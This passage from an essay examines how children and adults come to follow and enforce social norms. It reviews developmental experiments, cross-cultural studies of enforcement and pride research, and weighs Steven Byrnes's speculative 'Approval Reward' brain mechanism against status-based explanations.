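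The version based on approval can explain more. If approval has become rewarding in itself, a child can learn a useless rule as easily as a useful one, and can learn to condemn others when adults praise her for it. She might feel pleased in private by imagining the praise, which would be close to pride. But this version explains norms by a wish for approval, as Byrnes does, rather than by the usefulness of what they require. It differs from his account mainly in holding that people acquire the wish after birth.

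## How children and adults notice and enforce norms

The habit account explains condemnation less well than any other part of norm-following. Children begin to correct other people while they are still learning to talk, and *The emergence of human prosociality* explains why this interests psychologists. A person who keeps a norm may only want to stay out of trouble, but a bystander who objects to a breach that doesn't affect her seems to care about the group's way of doing things for its own sake. This inference is safer for small children than for adults, who have had more time to learn that others trust people who condemn wrongdoing.

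### Correcting a puppet

For *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) invented games that no child could have played before. In one, called "daxing", a player pushed a block across a board with a wooden bat until it fell into a gutter. Tilting the board also made the block slide into the gutter. The experimenter showed both actions to 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds in Germany. In one version, the experimenter called the pushing "daxing" and treated the tilting as a mistake. In the other, the experimenter presented both simply as things one could do.

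A puppet called Max then tilted the board. In the first version he had said he was going to dax, and in the second he had said only that he was going to show the child something. Three-year-olds were more likely to object in the first version, saying things like "It does not go like this!" Two-year-olds rarely said such things. But when the researchers also counted orders such as "Take the stick!", children objected more in the first version, where tilting was a mistake, and the two age groups did not clearly differ. Tilting still got the block into the gutter, so the children were not complaining that Max's method had failed.

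In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds built with some blocks, then learned a game in which one block served as a die and the others went through holes in a wall. Max then came in and started building, and the only difference was whether he had said he wanted to play the game or would rather build. The children protested far more if he had said he wanted to play. Two-year-olds who learned a simpler game showed the same pattern, though again they gave orders and did not cite a rule.

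A sceptic could say that the children were giving Max advice. He had said he wanted to dax and was failing, so they told him how. Before the games began, Max made practical mistakes, such as forgetting something he needed, and many children corrected those too. The children who helped most then also tended to protest most later. Rakoczy and colleagues think some children were simply too shy to interrupt. But because children also correct practical mistakes, a correction alone does not show that a child has a norm in mind.

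*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises the related objection that the rules defining a game are not social norms, so these experiments provide limited evidence about how children come to understand norms. Someone who moves a bishop sideways is no longer playing chess, but a man can break the norm against wearing a hat in church without leaving the church.

### A rule from a single action

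Later experiments did not use the game. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) showed children new actions without telling them "this is the way it goes". The children still acted as if there were a right and a wrong way to do them, even when the adult had not been teaching them.

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, gave 48 three-year-olds even fewer cues that an action followed a norm. In one condition, a stranger sat writing at a separate table. She rummaged in her bag, laughed at what she found, and used one object to push another, apparently on impulse. In a second condition, she made the same movement by accident and said "Oops!" In a third, an adult sitting with the child said "Look!" and then did it on purpose. A puppet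 who had been asleep then took the objects and got the same result in a different way. He said only "Now I have that!" and never named a game that he could be playing incorrectly.

Schmidt and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds will infer a rule from one deliberate action and enforce it on others. They reached the same conclusion in a second experiment using rubbish from a bin bag, such as crumpled paper and a damaged snail shell. They included an accidental version of the action to check whether the children had merely got used to correcting a clumsy puppet. In that case, the children would have corrected the puppet as often after an accident as after a deliberate action.

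Their definition of protest was broad, however. A child could protest by telling the puppet he was wrong, but also by showing him the woman's way of doing it or by telling an adult "He does it differently!" Showing the puppet another way to push a snail shell is much milder than condemning him. The researchers also excluded three children who had neither corrected nor helped the puppet during the warm-up, so the results describe children who were already willing to step in.

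The stranger paid the children no attention and had done nothing to earn their admiration. This counts slightly against Byrnes's view that people take their norms from those they like and admire. He could reply that people notice far more norms than they adopt. For example, a new employee soon works out the habits and rules of every clique in the office, and only later comes to care about the rules of one of them.

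People easily mistake what is common for what is required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies in which children and adults in the United States and China learned that some behaviour was common in a group, and then thought worse of members who behaved differently. Wearing comfortable shoes is also common, but nobody infers a rule about it, possibly because its obvious purpose explains the behaviour without one. Schmidt and colleagues deliberately chose actions with no obvious purpose, because a child can easily interpret these as the way something is done.

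### The same action as a method and as a custom

If this answer is right, an adult should be able to turn a useful method into a norm by describing it differently. For example, she might stroke the lid of a box with a feather, open it and take out a sticker. A child who then gets the sticker without using the feather has done nothing wrong if the adult said "this is how I get the sticker", but has broken a rule if she said "this is how we open the box". Comparing how children react in the two cases comes close to comparing comfortable shoes with hats in church, with the advantage that the action stays the same.

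*Do Children Copy an Expert or a Majority?* used a design of this kind with children aged four to seven. Both conditions used the same two puzzle boxes. In one, the aim was to get prizes out, and in the other, the researchers gave the boxes a more normative character. They had considered comparing table manners with a box that held a prize, but those tasks would have differed in many ways besides the framing. According to earlier research summarised in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, children sometimes copy only the result and sometimes the whole process, depending partly on whether they are learning a practical skill or a social convention.

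*Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* reports an experiment in which children aged three and a half chose the items they liked best for a pretend tea party. Someone then recommended different items, either as what the group always uses or as a personal preference. The children gave up their own choice more often when they heard what the group uses, though still only 28 per cent of the time. This pattern was the same whether the speaker was an adult or another child, so the children were not just obeying adults. No one had said that they "should" do anything.

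The tea party compares a norm with a personal taste, and wearing comfortable shoes is not quite either. Children might have switched to the blue cup even more readily if the speaker had said that it keeps tea warm, so how often they conform can't distinguish a norm from good advice. Their response to a guest who prefers cold tea and picks another cup would be more informative. If they had taken the remark as advice, they should let her use it, but if they thought the blue cup was the proper one, they might still object.

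In over-imitation, children copy steps that contribute nothing to the result. They do this even when they recognise that a step is superfluous, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy among others. Chimpanzees tend to skip such steps. The encyclopedia also cites work by Kenward and by Rakoczy and Schmidt finding that children watch whether others perform the whole sequence and criticise those who leave something out.

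Copying useless steps does not by itself show that a child has a norm in mind. A child who can't see how a box works may reasonably suspect that a useless step releases a catch. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found that children and adults copied irrelevant actions even when they didn't know they were in an experiment, and did so independently of any social interaction. It suggests that people more likely copy everything at first and drop the useless parts later, or automatically assume that each deliberate step is necessary. People can copy in either of these ways without wanting approval.

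A child's belief that the feather helps open the box explains copying better than it explains criticism. A child who thinks the feather releases a catch has a reason to warn a friend who forgets to use it, but no reason to keep objecting once the friend has opened the box without it. If she still objects, she is treating the feather as more than a way to open the box. Protest after a successful shortcut is therefore better evidence of a norm than faithful copying is.

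Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested whether children copy in order to be like people they approve of. They showed 89 preschool children a scene in which one person wronged another and someone else helped. If children copied for this reason, they should have copied the helper's unnecessary actions and refused to copy the wrongdoer's. They copied both equally, and preferred the helper's way only after they realised that the task had more than one solution. Approval therefore seems to affect which way a child chooses once she knows several, while her initial copying is much less selective. Byrnes's drive could explain that choice, but the initial copying probably has a simpler cause.

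These studies support his claim that people relate to norms in a special way, since a few words about what a group does can change how a child responds to the same choice. They also give some support to Barnett's suggestion that people moralise what others teach them to see in moral terms, because in each case somebody had to supply the framing. But the teaching was very light, with no praise, disappointment or moral vocabulary, and it could work only on children who already took "we always do it" as a reason.

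### Enforcement across societies

Most of this research comes from middle-class families in Europe and North America. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) studied 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. The children came from cities in Germany, India and Argentina, and from five rural communities in Africa and South America. Half of them learned to sort wooden blocks by colour and half by shape. A man on a video told both groups, "This is how you play this game."

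One child then watched another play. Some pairs had learned the same rule, while others had unknowingly learned different rules, so the player seemed to the observer to be playing wrongly. Observers intervened about three and a half times as often when the rules differed. They intervened more on average in every society, though in Leipzig the uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlapped.

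Haiǁom children in Namibia intervened the most to enforce norms, and children in Leipzig the least. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected the weakest enforcement among the Haiǁom, who are recently settled hunter-gatherers, because such communities tend to be egalitarian and tolerant of children who don't comply. The researchers suggest that the task may have resembled the way Haiǁom children usually play, which is quite rough and has little adult supervision.

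Despite the interventions, only 20 of the 188 players switched to the observer's rule. Those 20 had faced an average of 22 interventions, compared with about nine for those who did not switch. The observers hardly punished anyone. They pointed, shook their heads and moved the blocks themselves, and very rarely held or pushed the other child. The researchers acknowledge that some observers may simply have wanted to teach a friend the game.

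The spread and early onset of this behaviour do not show that children are born with it. Six-year-olds everywhere have been told off for years, and even two-year-olds have often heard "not like that". The youngest children in this research are 18 months old. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen‐Month‐Old Infants Correct Non‐Conforming Actions by Others*, taught them a simple game-like action and found that they corrected people who did something else, but those infants already had a year and a half of social experience.

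Learning also seems to contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a finding that how well children understand normative language at 18 months predicts how much they enforce norms a year later. Schmidt and colleagues note in another paper that children under three don't seem to infer rules as readily as three-year-olds, and may need more support or verbal instruction. But this evidence doesn't settle the matter, because an innate capacity could also mature slowly.

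### Adults as bystanders

Adults will sometimes pay to punish a wrong that they have only witnessed. This is called third-party punishment because the punisher is neither the offender nor the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments on it, including work by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004). The trust that a punisher gains by defending a norm may be worth more to her than the money she paid.

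Outside the laboratory, adults are much less confrontational. When researchers asked people to record how they responded to breaches of norms in daily life, few reported confronting the offender. More often, people gossiped about the offender or avoided him. Those who did confront someone were often the victims or cared about the victim. Studies of small-scale societies have also found that punishment by third parties is rare. Even in experiments, bystanders who have the option tend to prefer rewarding people who keep a norm to punishing those who break it. Observers also think better of someone who helps a victim than of someone who punishes the culprit.

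Societies also differ in how they think people should respond to norm violations. Kanngiesser and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Eriksson and colleagues that asked people in 57 societies about this. German adults considered it less appropriate to confront the violator, verbally or physically, than Indian and Argentinian adults did, and more appropriate to gossip or do nothing. The adults were judging imagined cases, but their opinions match the behaviour of the children in Leipzig, who intervened less than those in Pune and La Plata.

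This variation counts against the idea that people simply have an urge to punish. They seem to learn from their community when to speak up and when to complain behind someone's back, and a wish for approval would make them pay attention to those expectations. A woman who admires tactful people could defend a norm by raising an eyebrow, while her cousin abroad could defend it by shouting.

### How enforcement could begin

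Byrnes explains norm enforcement as an extension of the wish for approval. If a man's friends admire honesty, he wants them to associate him with honesty. He can do this by being honest in front of them and by criticising people who lie.

A reader of his work on Approval Reward objected that this explanation assumes what it should explain. Criticising a liar makes a man look honest only if onlookers already take criticism as a sign that the critic values honesty. If nobody has learned to take it that way, nobody expects approval for criticising, so nobody has a reason to do it. Then nobody sees the examples from which they could learn what criticism means. A wish for approval could keep enforcement going but could not start it. Sympathy for victims might start it where a breach does harm, but people also punish harmless breaches, such as wearing unfashionable clothes.

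Byrnes answered in two steps, starting with a conflict that involves no norm. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents must pick one. The more Beth argues for sushi, the more likely Alice is to have a disappointing evening, so Alice begins to see her less as a friend and more as an enemy. Alice gets angry and may enjoy Beth's annoyance or try to provoke her. Everyone sees such quarrels and learns that people who treat someone as an enemy usually dislike something that person is doing.

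In the second step, people use this pattern. Carol admires Doris, and Doris likes baggy jeans. When Carol gets angry at Ella for wearing tight ones, Doris will infer that Carol strongly favours baggy jeans. Carol expects this, and getting angry at Ella seems a good idea to her because Doris would approve. She may become really angry or only act angry. The reader who raised the problem found the answer plausible, if Byrnes could explain how someone moves from friend to enemy. Byrnes concedes that he hasn't worked out this mechanism in detail.

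The answer breaks the circle, because people get angry with those who obstruct them whether or not any norms exist. It also explains how people could come to enforce a rule that benefits nobody. But only the first people to enforce norms faced the original problem. A child born today grows up among people who already criticise each other, and she can see how others react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which children felt more positive towards people who objected to a breach than towards those who let it pass. Children who like enforcers could easily come to expect approval for enforcing norms themselves.

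The experiments with children fit the hostile first step less well. Children who show a puppet the right way to push a snail shell do not seem to see the puppet as an enemy, and Kanngiesser's observers mostly pointed and rearranged blocks. Enforcement may have grown out of teaching and helping as well as quarrels. In the 2016 experiment, the adult also turned away to write something down while the puppet acted, so a child who protested had no attentive adult to impress. Byrnes would have to say that the child imagined the adult's approval or hoped to attract it by speaking up.

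*Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* suggests that children also enforce norms because they care how things are going in the group. It notes that from about age three, children protest about activities they aren't taking part in and speak of how "we" do things. This concern could lead them to enforce norms even when no one is watching. But they may have picked up the "we" from adults. In the five small-scale societies that Kanngiesser and colleagues studied, children clearly preferred "no" and "don't do it" to mentioning the rule, so impersonal language about rules is a poor guide to what motivates children everywhere.

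The two-step answer also has trouble explaining why nobody tries to win approval by getting angry at people in tight shoes. Doris presumably likes comfortable shoes as well as baggy jeans, so if Carol can win her approval by getting angry at people in tight jeans, the same should work for tight shoes. Byrnes could reply that Doris likes comfortable shoes on her own feet and doesn't care what Ella wears, whereas she thinks better of people who wear baggy jeans. This reply is sensible, but it means Carol's anger can win Doris's approval only where Doris already judges other people by what they do. The story of Carol and Ella doesn't explain how Doris came to judge people by their jeans and not by their shoes.

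## Pride, and a proposed brain mechanism for the drive

Pride in keeping a norm is the pleasure a person takes in having done the right thing, or in being the kind of person who does it. Suppose a woman finds a wallet with €200 in it on an empty train and posts it back to its owner without a note. She can feel this pride on the way home from the postbox, when nobody suspects her or has thanked her. It differs from the relief she would feel once the wallet was gone if she had feared that a camera had filmed her picking it up, and from the enjoyment of praise if the owner traced her and thanked her.

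Relief depends on an earlier fear or discomfort, and it only returns a person to how she felt before. Byrnes writes in *Social drives 1* (2025) that ending someone else's suffering brings relief, but he thinks people usually end up feeling better than they did to begin with. He attributes the extra pleasure to Approval Reward, his name for a proposed innate reward that people get when others seem to feel good about them.

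Adam Smith distinguished pride from the enjoyment of praise in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He wrote that a person desires "not only praise, but praise-worthiness", meaning that she wants to deserve praise even if nobody gives it to her. Smith thought that a sensible person gets little satisfaction from praise for something she didn't do, and can be content with her own good conduct even if nobody noticed it. She judges whether she deserves praise by imagining how an impartial, well-informed spectator would see her.

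Smith denied that the wish to be praiseworthy comes entirely from the wish for praise, but Byrnes's theory implies that it mostly does. Byrnes proposes that other people's approval is rewarding to the brain, and that imagined approval is too. He tries to use this to explain why a woman beside a postbox is pleased with herself.

### Whether pride follows other people's values

If pride comes from imagined approval, people should feel proudest of what those around them value most. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, with 2,085 people in 16 countries. The researchers described 25 acts and traits. Some participants rated how proud they would feel if each description were true of them, and others rated how highly they would think of someone else who fit it.

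The two sets of ratings matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.82 within a country, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers compared pride in one country with the opinions of people in another, the correlation was still 0.75. Other pleasant emotions did not follow the audience's opinions in the same way.

Most of these participants lived in industrial societies, so Sznycer and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with 567 people in ten small-scale societies, including communities in Nicaragua, Nigeria and Siberia. *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies* reports an average correlation of 0.66 within communities, but 0.29 between communities. Byrnes would expect roughly this pattern if people everywhere take pride in what their neighbours admire, and what neighbours admire varies somewhat from place to place.

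The match could also arise because people who grow up together tend to share values. A woman might say she would be proud of her generosity because she values generosity herself, without considering what anyone else thinks. In a better test, researchers would study people who disagree with those around them and check whether their pride follows their own values or those of the people around them.

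People take pride in talents as well as in keeping norms, so Sznycer's results support a link between pride and approval in general, not one specific to norms.

### From another person's smile to a reward

A theory of how the brain produces pride has to explain how innate drives can make people care about things they have to learn about, such as reputation. Byrnes places innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but people learn what honesty, jeans and reputations are after birth, mainly with the cortex, and genes can't specify in advance which cortical cells will come to represent these things. Genes therefore can't wire an innate drive directly to having a good reputation. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the drive responds to something much simpler, how another person seems to feel.

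The process begins when a person, say Ahmed, notices his manager Zoe. Simple detectors in Ahmed's brainstem respond to faces, voices and the way people walk, and together they produce a signal that he is dealing with another person. For a fraction of a second, this signal makes his brain stop attending to the state of his own body. Any feeling his brain represents in that moment is therefore likely to be one he associates with Zoe. If she looks delighted, the pattern that normally goes with his own pleasure becomes active in response to her delight. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", though he adds that the term may overstate what is only a learned association between Zoe and a feeling.

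Two further quantities determine what Ahmed's brain does with this information. The first is whether he regards Zoe as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure feels good to him, and an enemy's feels bad. The second is arousal, a brief jump in alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake. Leaving out several complications, one can write the proposal as

reward = s × a × f

where f is how good or bad Zoe seems to feel, s is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and a is arousal, from 0 to 1. Suppose that Zoe's delight counts as 5 and that meeting her raises Ahmed's arousal to 0.8. His reward is then 1 × 0.8 × 5 = 4. An equally delighted neighbour, who raises his arousal only to 0.2, gives him a reward of 1. If Zoe were his enemy, her delight would give him −4, which he would experience as unpleasant. Byrnes thinks the real relationship is messier. Very high arousal, for example, can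 be unpleasant in itself.

So far, this mechanism would make Ahmed want Zoe to be happy, but it wouldn't make him especially care what she thinks of him. Byrnes argues that he comes to care because he reacts most strongly when Zoe looks him in the eye, turns to face him or says "hey", and she is almost certainly thinking about him when she does these things. Her feelings at those moments bring him the largest rewards, and they are mostly feelings about him. He therefore learns to want her to feel good when she thinks of him, so one circuit could produce both compassion and a wish for approval.

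*Social drives 1* divides the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether she is thinking about the person receiving the reward.

| | She is thinking about him | She is not thinking about him |
|---|---|---|
| He sees her as a friend | Approval Reward: he wants her to think well of him | Sympathy Reward: he wants her to be happy |
| He sees her as an enemy | Provocation Reward: he wants to pick a fight with her | Schadenfreude Reward: he wants her to suffer |

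Byrnes thinks compassion and the wish for approval share a circuit, but among the people he knows, those with a lot of one don't always have a lot of the other. He explains the difference by what usually sets off the circuit in each person. Someone who barely notices a stranger across the room, but reacts strongly when a person looks straight at her, will get most of her rewards while others are thinking about her. She will come to care more about being liked than about other people's happiness.

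Byrnes has also changed his mind about whose approval matters. He used to think that Zoe's good opinion would please Ahmed only to the extent that he admired her. He now thinks it depends on how important his dealings with her seem, provided that he doesn't see her as an enemy. On the newer view, an employee could take pride in meeting the standards of a manager she considers mediocre. Byrnes's original wording, which referred to people one likes and admires, would not lead us to expect this.

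### Rewards from imagined approval

Zoe is not on the train when Ahmed finds a wallet, so the theory also has to explain how her approval could reward him when she isn't there. Byrnes points out that people can get a reward just by thinking. If an important person makes a puzzling remark and Ahmed realises an hour later that it was a compliment, he feels pleased then, although nothing around him has changed.

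Byrnes uses the example of a large spider to explain why a brain might work this way. A simple detector can recognise a spider that is in view. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, a person could stop the feeling by closing her eyes. She is safer if knowing that a spider is nearby also feels bad, so the brain learns which thoughts go with spiders, and those thoughts set off the same innate reaction. Byrnes thinks that thoughts of an absent friend set off social reactions in the same way.

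This seems to conflict with his argument against Millidge that borrowed good feelings soon fade. Byrnes answers that experience will correct a person's expectation if the resemblance affects only what they expect. But if the resemblance sets off the reward signal itself, the person really does get a reward, so there is no mistaken expectation to correct.

This answer works only if the brain doesn't also correct the link between the thought and the reward signal. Byrnes suggests that the relevant part of the brain learns while a person attends to her own bodily feelings, and stops or nearly stops learning while she imagines someone else's. If he is wrong, imagined approval should fade much as he says Millidge's borrowed good feelings would.

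Imagined approval is much weaker than a real compliment, but it is available at any time. Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone becomes addicted to it, and guesses that some people might turn their attention to how they look from outside 10,000 times a day. He says the feeling they get from this is sometimes what we call pride. His evidence is mostly introspective. When someone he respects praises one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it, and he eventually concluded that he was faintly imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

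Even if imagined applause feels good, people can't simply summon it, which is part of why they bother to earn it. How Ahmed imagines his friends reacting depends on what he has learned about them, so if they despise thieves, he will struggle to picture them applauding a theft. His imagined friends can also know things that his real friends don't. Byrnes remarks that our reward function, unlike our friends, has access to our thoughts, which brings his theory close to Smith's well-informed spectator.

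But people can also imagine an audience they have fooled. A cyclist who has taken drugs to win a race may enjoy picturing the cheering crowd, as long as he doesn't picture how it would react if it knew about the drugs. Smith would say that the cyclist wants praise without caring whether he deserves it. Byrnes's theory allows for both the cyclist and the woman with the wallet, but it doesn't predict which kind of audience a person will imagine.

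### The baggy jeans

Byrnes illustrates the theory with a group of friends who like baggy jeans. Suppose Sam, who is 15, turns up in a pair for the first time, and two older boys grin at him. Their pleasure, directed at him, is rewarding, so he begins to want to wear baggy jeans and starts to follow the norm.

The next weekend he wears them in a town where he knows nobody. As he passes a shop window, he thinks for an instant of how his friends would react if they could see him, and feels a little proud. Then he sees a stranger in skinny jeans and mutters that the man looks like a dork. Byrnes thinks that Sam feels pride here too, because he is imagining his friends' pleasure at hearing him defend their style. On Monday he tells them the story and gets their actual approval. (How people first came to take such mockery as a sign of loyalty is the puzzle that Byrnes tried to solve with Alice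 and Beth's quarrel over pizza.)

The sociologist Christine Horne has a similar explanation for why people confront those who break norms. According to Washington State University's *Confronting bad behavior*, her theory suggests that a woman who hears bad language at a playground is much more likely to object if she is with like-minded friends than if she is alone, because they will support her and think well of her for speaking up. This fits Byrnes's view that imagined approval is weaker than real approval, though Horne's theory can explain the difference without imagined approval.

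Byrnes himself describes another way for people to pick up their idols' tastes. In *Social status part 2/2*, he imagines a teenage fan meeting a pop singer whom she will never see again. The fan admires the singer so much that she likes anything connected with her, even though she isn't trying to impress her. If the singer wants to go to a certain bar, the fan decides that it must be wonderful. The reverse happens to a girl who looks down on a classmate and starts to hate even the way the classmate walks.

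Sam, like the fan, may simply associate baggy jeans with boys he admires and skinny jeans with boys he doesn't. That would explain what he wears and what he dislikes on other people, even if he never imagines anyone's approval. It explains his pride less well, since a person can love a pair of jeans without thinking any better of himself for wearing them. One could distinguish association from imagined approval by telling Sam that the older boys hate being copied. If he liked the jeans only by association, he would have little reason to be embarrassed.

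### How approved desires come to feel like one's own

Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people identify with some of their desires and disown others. He imagines a woman who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If her friends admire the outdoor life and find reading embarrassing, she will probably see walking as what she really wants and reading as a weakness. When she stays in bed, she will say that her legs were sore and that she is addicted to a silly book. If her friends were bookish, she would be more likely to see reading as her real wish and blame her walks on restlessness.

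Byrnes explains this by distinguishing two kinds of thought. A person can feel a pain in her knee without thinking about herself. But she does have to think about herself to picture herself as someone with an injured knee, and people usually picture themselves roughly as others would see them. He therefore thinks that thoughts about oneself bring a little imagined approval or disapproval. On his account, the desires a person experiences as her own are mostly the ones that feel good when she pictures herself having them. They are also the ones she uses willpower to support, and would strengthen if a drug or therapy could do it.

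Some evolutionary psychologists attribute this tendency to an instinct for self-deception, which Byrnes considers implausible as neuroscience. He used to favour a simpler explanation, that people want to have admirable traits and so talk themselves into believing they have them. In his current account, they needn't deceive themselves, because the walker really does find it more pleasant to think of herself as someone who loves the outdoors.

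The woman with the wallet may likewise enjoy the thought "I'm an honest person" without planning to win anyone's admiration. But if Byrnes is right, people's self-image should change with the company they keep. A keen reader who joins a walking club and loses touch with her old friends should, over some years, come to describe her reading as a bad habit. Byrnes allows that people can also like or dislike their self-image for reasons unrelated to other people, so a few readers who stayed proud of their reading would not refute him.

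### When nobody will find out

Some of the people who waited alone in the traffic-light experiments may have been imagining a witness. Byrnes thinks that a person who is certain nobody will find out still feels some reluctance to do what her friends would condemn. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. She may know that the spider can't get out and still feel anxious, because her anxiety responds to the thought of the spider rather than to her estimate of the danger. Similarly, taking money from an unguarded cash box resembles occasions when people caught and scolded her, and that resemblance is enough to make the idea unpleasant.

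He claims only that the effect exists, at least in the short term, and says it may be very small. A large enough temptation will outweigh it. Fears of harmless things also tend to fade with exposure, so the comparison suggests that someone who steals for years without anyone noticing should find stealing easier over time. A person with a separate, basic motive to obey norms would have no such reason to find it easier.

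People can also break a norm without feeling much disapproval in the first place. Byrnes lists several ways this can happen. An employee who takes money from the office, for example, may not think about his manager at all, or may think only of "the company", which doesn't strike him as a person. He may see the manager as an enemy because she refused him a rise, or as too unimportant to worry about. Or he may persuade himself that she would understand. Since imagined disapproval hurts, he has a motive to think in these ways. For the same reason, people stop mentioning interests their friends dislike, and sometimes find new friends.

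The students who paid to leave Dana and colleagues' dictator game partly fit this account, since leaving spared them the thought of a disappointed stranger. But almost nobody left when the receiver would not have known about the game anyway. Most of these students evidently cared about what the real receiver would know, not what a receiver who knew everything would think, which is some evidence against the idea that people usually imagine a well-informed audience.

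### Evidence and conjecture about the brain

As Byrnes himself says, nobody has found the circuit he describes. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he says he becomes less confident as the argument goes on. He is sure that the brain has innate drives and inborn detectors for other people, and that learned thoughts can set off inborn reactions. He feels "pretty good" about the idea that the brain briefly sets aside its own bodily feelings to represent someone else's. He calls his specific examples of social instincts, including the one behind Approval Reward, speculative and "oversimplified at best".

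The arousal component has the firmest basis. Byrnes assigns it to the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the human brainstem whose activity can rise and fall within half a second. He doesn't know which cells would register that someone is a friend or an enemy, but guesses that they are somewhere in the middle part of the hypothalamus. He models them on the cells that control hunger, where one group is active when an animal is hungry, another is active when it is full, and each suppresses the other. To find the signal that another person is present, he suggests that researchers locate the brainstem's face detector, trace which cells it connects to, and study those cells one at a time.

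Byrnes cites experiments in which rats freed restrained rats only when they felt friendly towards them. This shows that an animal's helpfulness can depend on something like a friend-or-enemy setting. He concedes that his proposed circuit isn't needed to explain this behaviour, since rats might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

He also warns that there is no particular reason to expect a single circuit. In *Social drives 1*, he notes that two, three or seven separate circuits could have produced the behaviour he attributes to one. His own theory has changed quickly. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier account of the wish for admiration, telling readers they probably shouldn't bother with it and pointing them to his later work. Other researchers don't know much more about the mechanism. Gollwitzer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the emotional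 and cognitive processes that let a species develop and enforce norms remained "largely unknown".

Brain imaging gives some independent support to the claim that approval is rewarding. In *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum* (2008), Keise Izuma and colleagues scanned 19 people while they won money in a gambling task and while they read what they believed were strangers' opinions of their character. Flattering opinions activated the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to many kinds of reward. The active areas overlapped with those that responded to money.

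The overlap can't show that the pleasure of approval is innate, because the striatum also responded to money, which people learn to want. A brain scanner also measures changes in blood flow over several seconds, in patches of tissue that each contain a very large number of cells. It would be hard to use one to pick out small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, and harder still to detect an event that lasts a fraction of a second. Finally, the participants were reading other people's praise, so the study found that praise is rewarding but doesn't show whether people get a similar reward from keeping a rule when nobody knows they kept it.

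Izuma and colleagues came closer to that question in a second study in 2010. People in a scanner chose between donating money to charity and keeping it, and they donated more often when observers were watching. Activity in the lower part of the striatum was especially high before they donated in front of observers and before they kept the money in private. If imagined approval made private generosity strongly rewarding, one would expect especially high activity before private donations too. The finding is compatible with Byrnes's view that the private effect may be tiny, but it doesn't support his suggestion that people rely on a constant supply of imagined approval.

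### Whether the theory explains too much

One reader of Byrnes's work objected that Approval Reward is too loosely defined. Byrnes had used it to explain how someone saves for a car. Going without things is unpleasant now, and the car is three months away, so he argued that something must make saving feel good today. He thought it was usually the pride the saver feels when she tells her friends about her plan or imagines telling them. The reader replied that a concept that covers saving for a car can cover almost anything, and said he couldn't tell what it predicted that other explanations didn't.

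Byrnes looks for an immediate reward because he thinks the brain learns over very short intervals. In his view, people do something either because a reward has regularly followed it within about a second, or because they are consciously using it to get something else, as when someone goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. People enjoying a compliment are rarely thinking about the long-term advantages of a good reputation, so he concludes that the compliment must be rewarding in itself.

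This argument is reasonable for compliments but less convincing for the car. The saver may well think of the car each time she puts money aside, and by Byrnes's own rule that would be enough to motivate her. He needs evidence that pride usually motivates her more than the thought of the car does.

His treatment of rebels has a similar weakness. He says that people who believe they are rejecting society's norms to be their authentic selves are almost certainly following other norms, perhaps those of film characters or historical figures, or a norm of being authentic. This may often be true, but it again lets him find an admiring audience for almost anyone.

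The theory's riskier predictions come from its proposed mechanism. If one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, damage to it should weaken both. People whose arousal barely rises when others look at them should care little about approval and take little pride in keeping norms. Researchers can begin to check this by studying people with unusual social motives, such as sociopaths. If someone comes to see a friend as an enemy, her pride in keeping that friend's norms should drop quickly, even if the norms are still as useful to her.

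### Status as a rival explanation

A rival view is that people want status, which would explain many of the same facts. Psychologists distinguish dominance, which a boss has when employees obey her because she can fire them, from prestige, which a rock star has when fans follow him even though he can't punish them. On this view, people keep norms, take credit and do favours to gain prestige.

Byrnes thinks the wish for prestige is one of several results of Approval Reward. He compares his theory with the status theory using the example of someone who is about to give Zoe good news. On the status theory, the person looks forward to it because Zoe will be pleased and will therefore think a little more of them in future. On Byrnes's theory, the person looks forward to Zoe being pleased with them, and any gain in prestige is incidental. Byrnes believes his theory is correct but calls the dispute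 minor because he expects both theories to predict roughly the same behaviour.

They should differ when someone's good opinion can't bring any later benefit. A man with good news for a friend who has a few hours to live can't expect to benefit from her admiration, but he would probably still hurry to the hospital. Sympathy would explain some of this, but if he would also be hurt to hear that another visitor had got the credit, he must want her to be pleased with him in particular. A defender of the status theory could reply that he is acting out of habit, because pleasing people has brought him prestige all his life.

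The status theory also has trouble explaining why people with little status support the norms that rank them so low. *Hail Humans*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, observes that much of human nature is attuned to signs of relative status, and that most people have less than average. They are often tempted to abandon their society's norms, but most keep them anyway and even call attention to people who break them. A wish for approval explains this fairly easily, because a person near the bottom of society can still have friends who think well of her for being honest. The status theory can explain it too, if people near the bottom are afraid of falling further.

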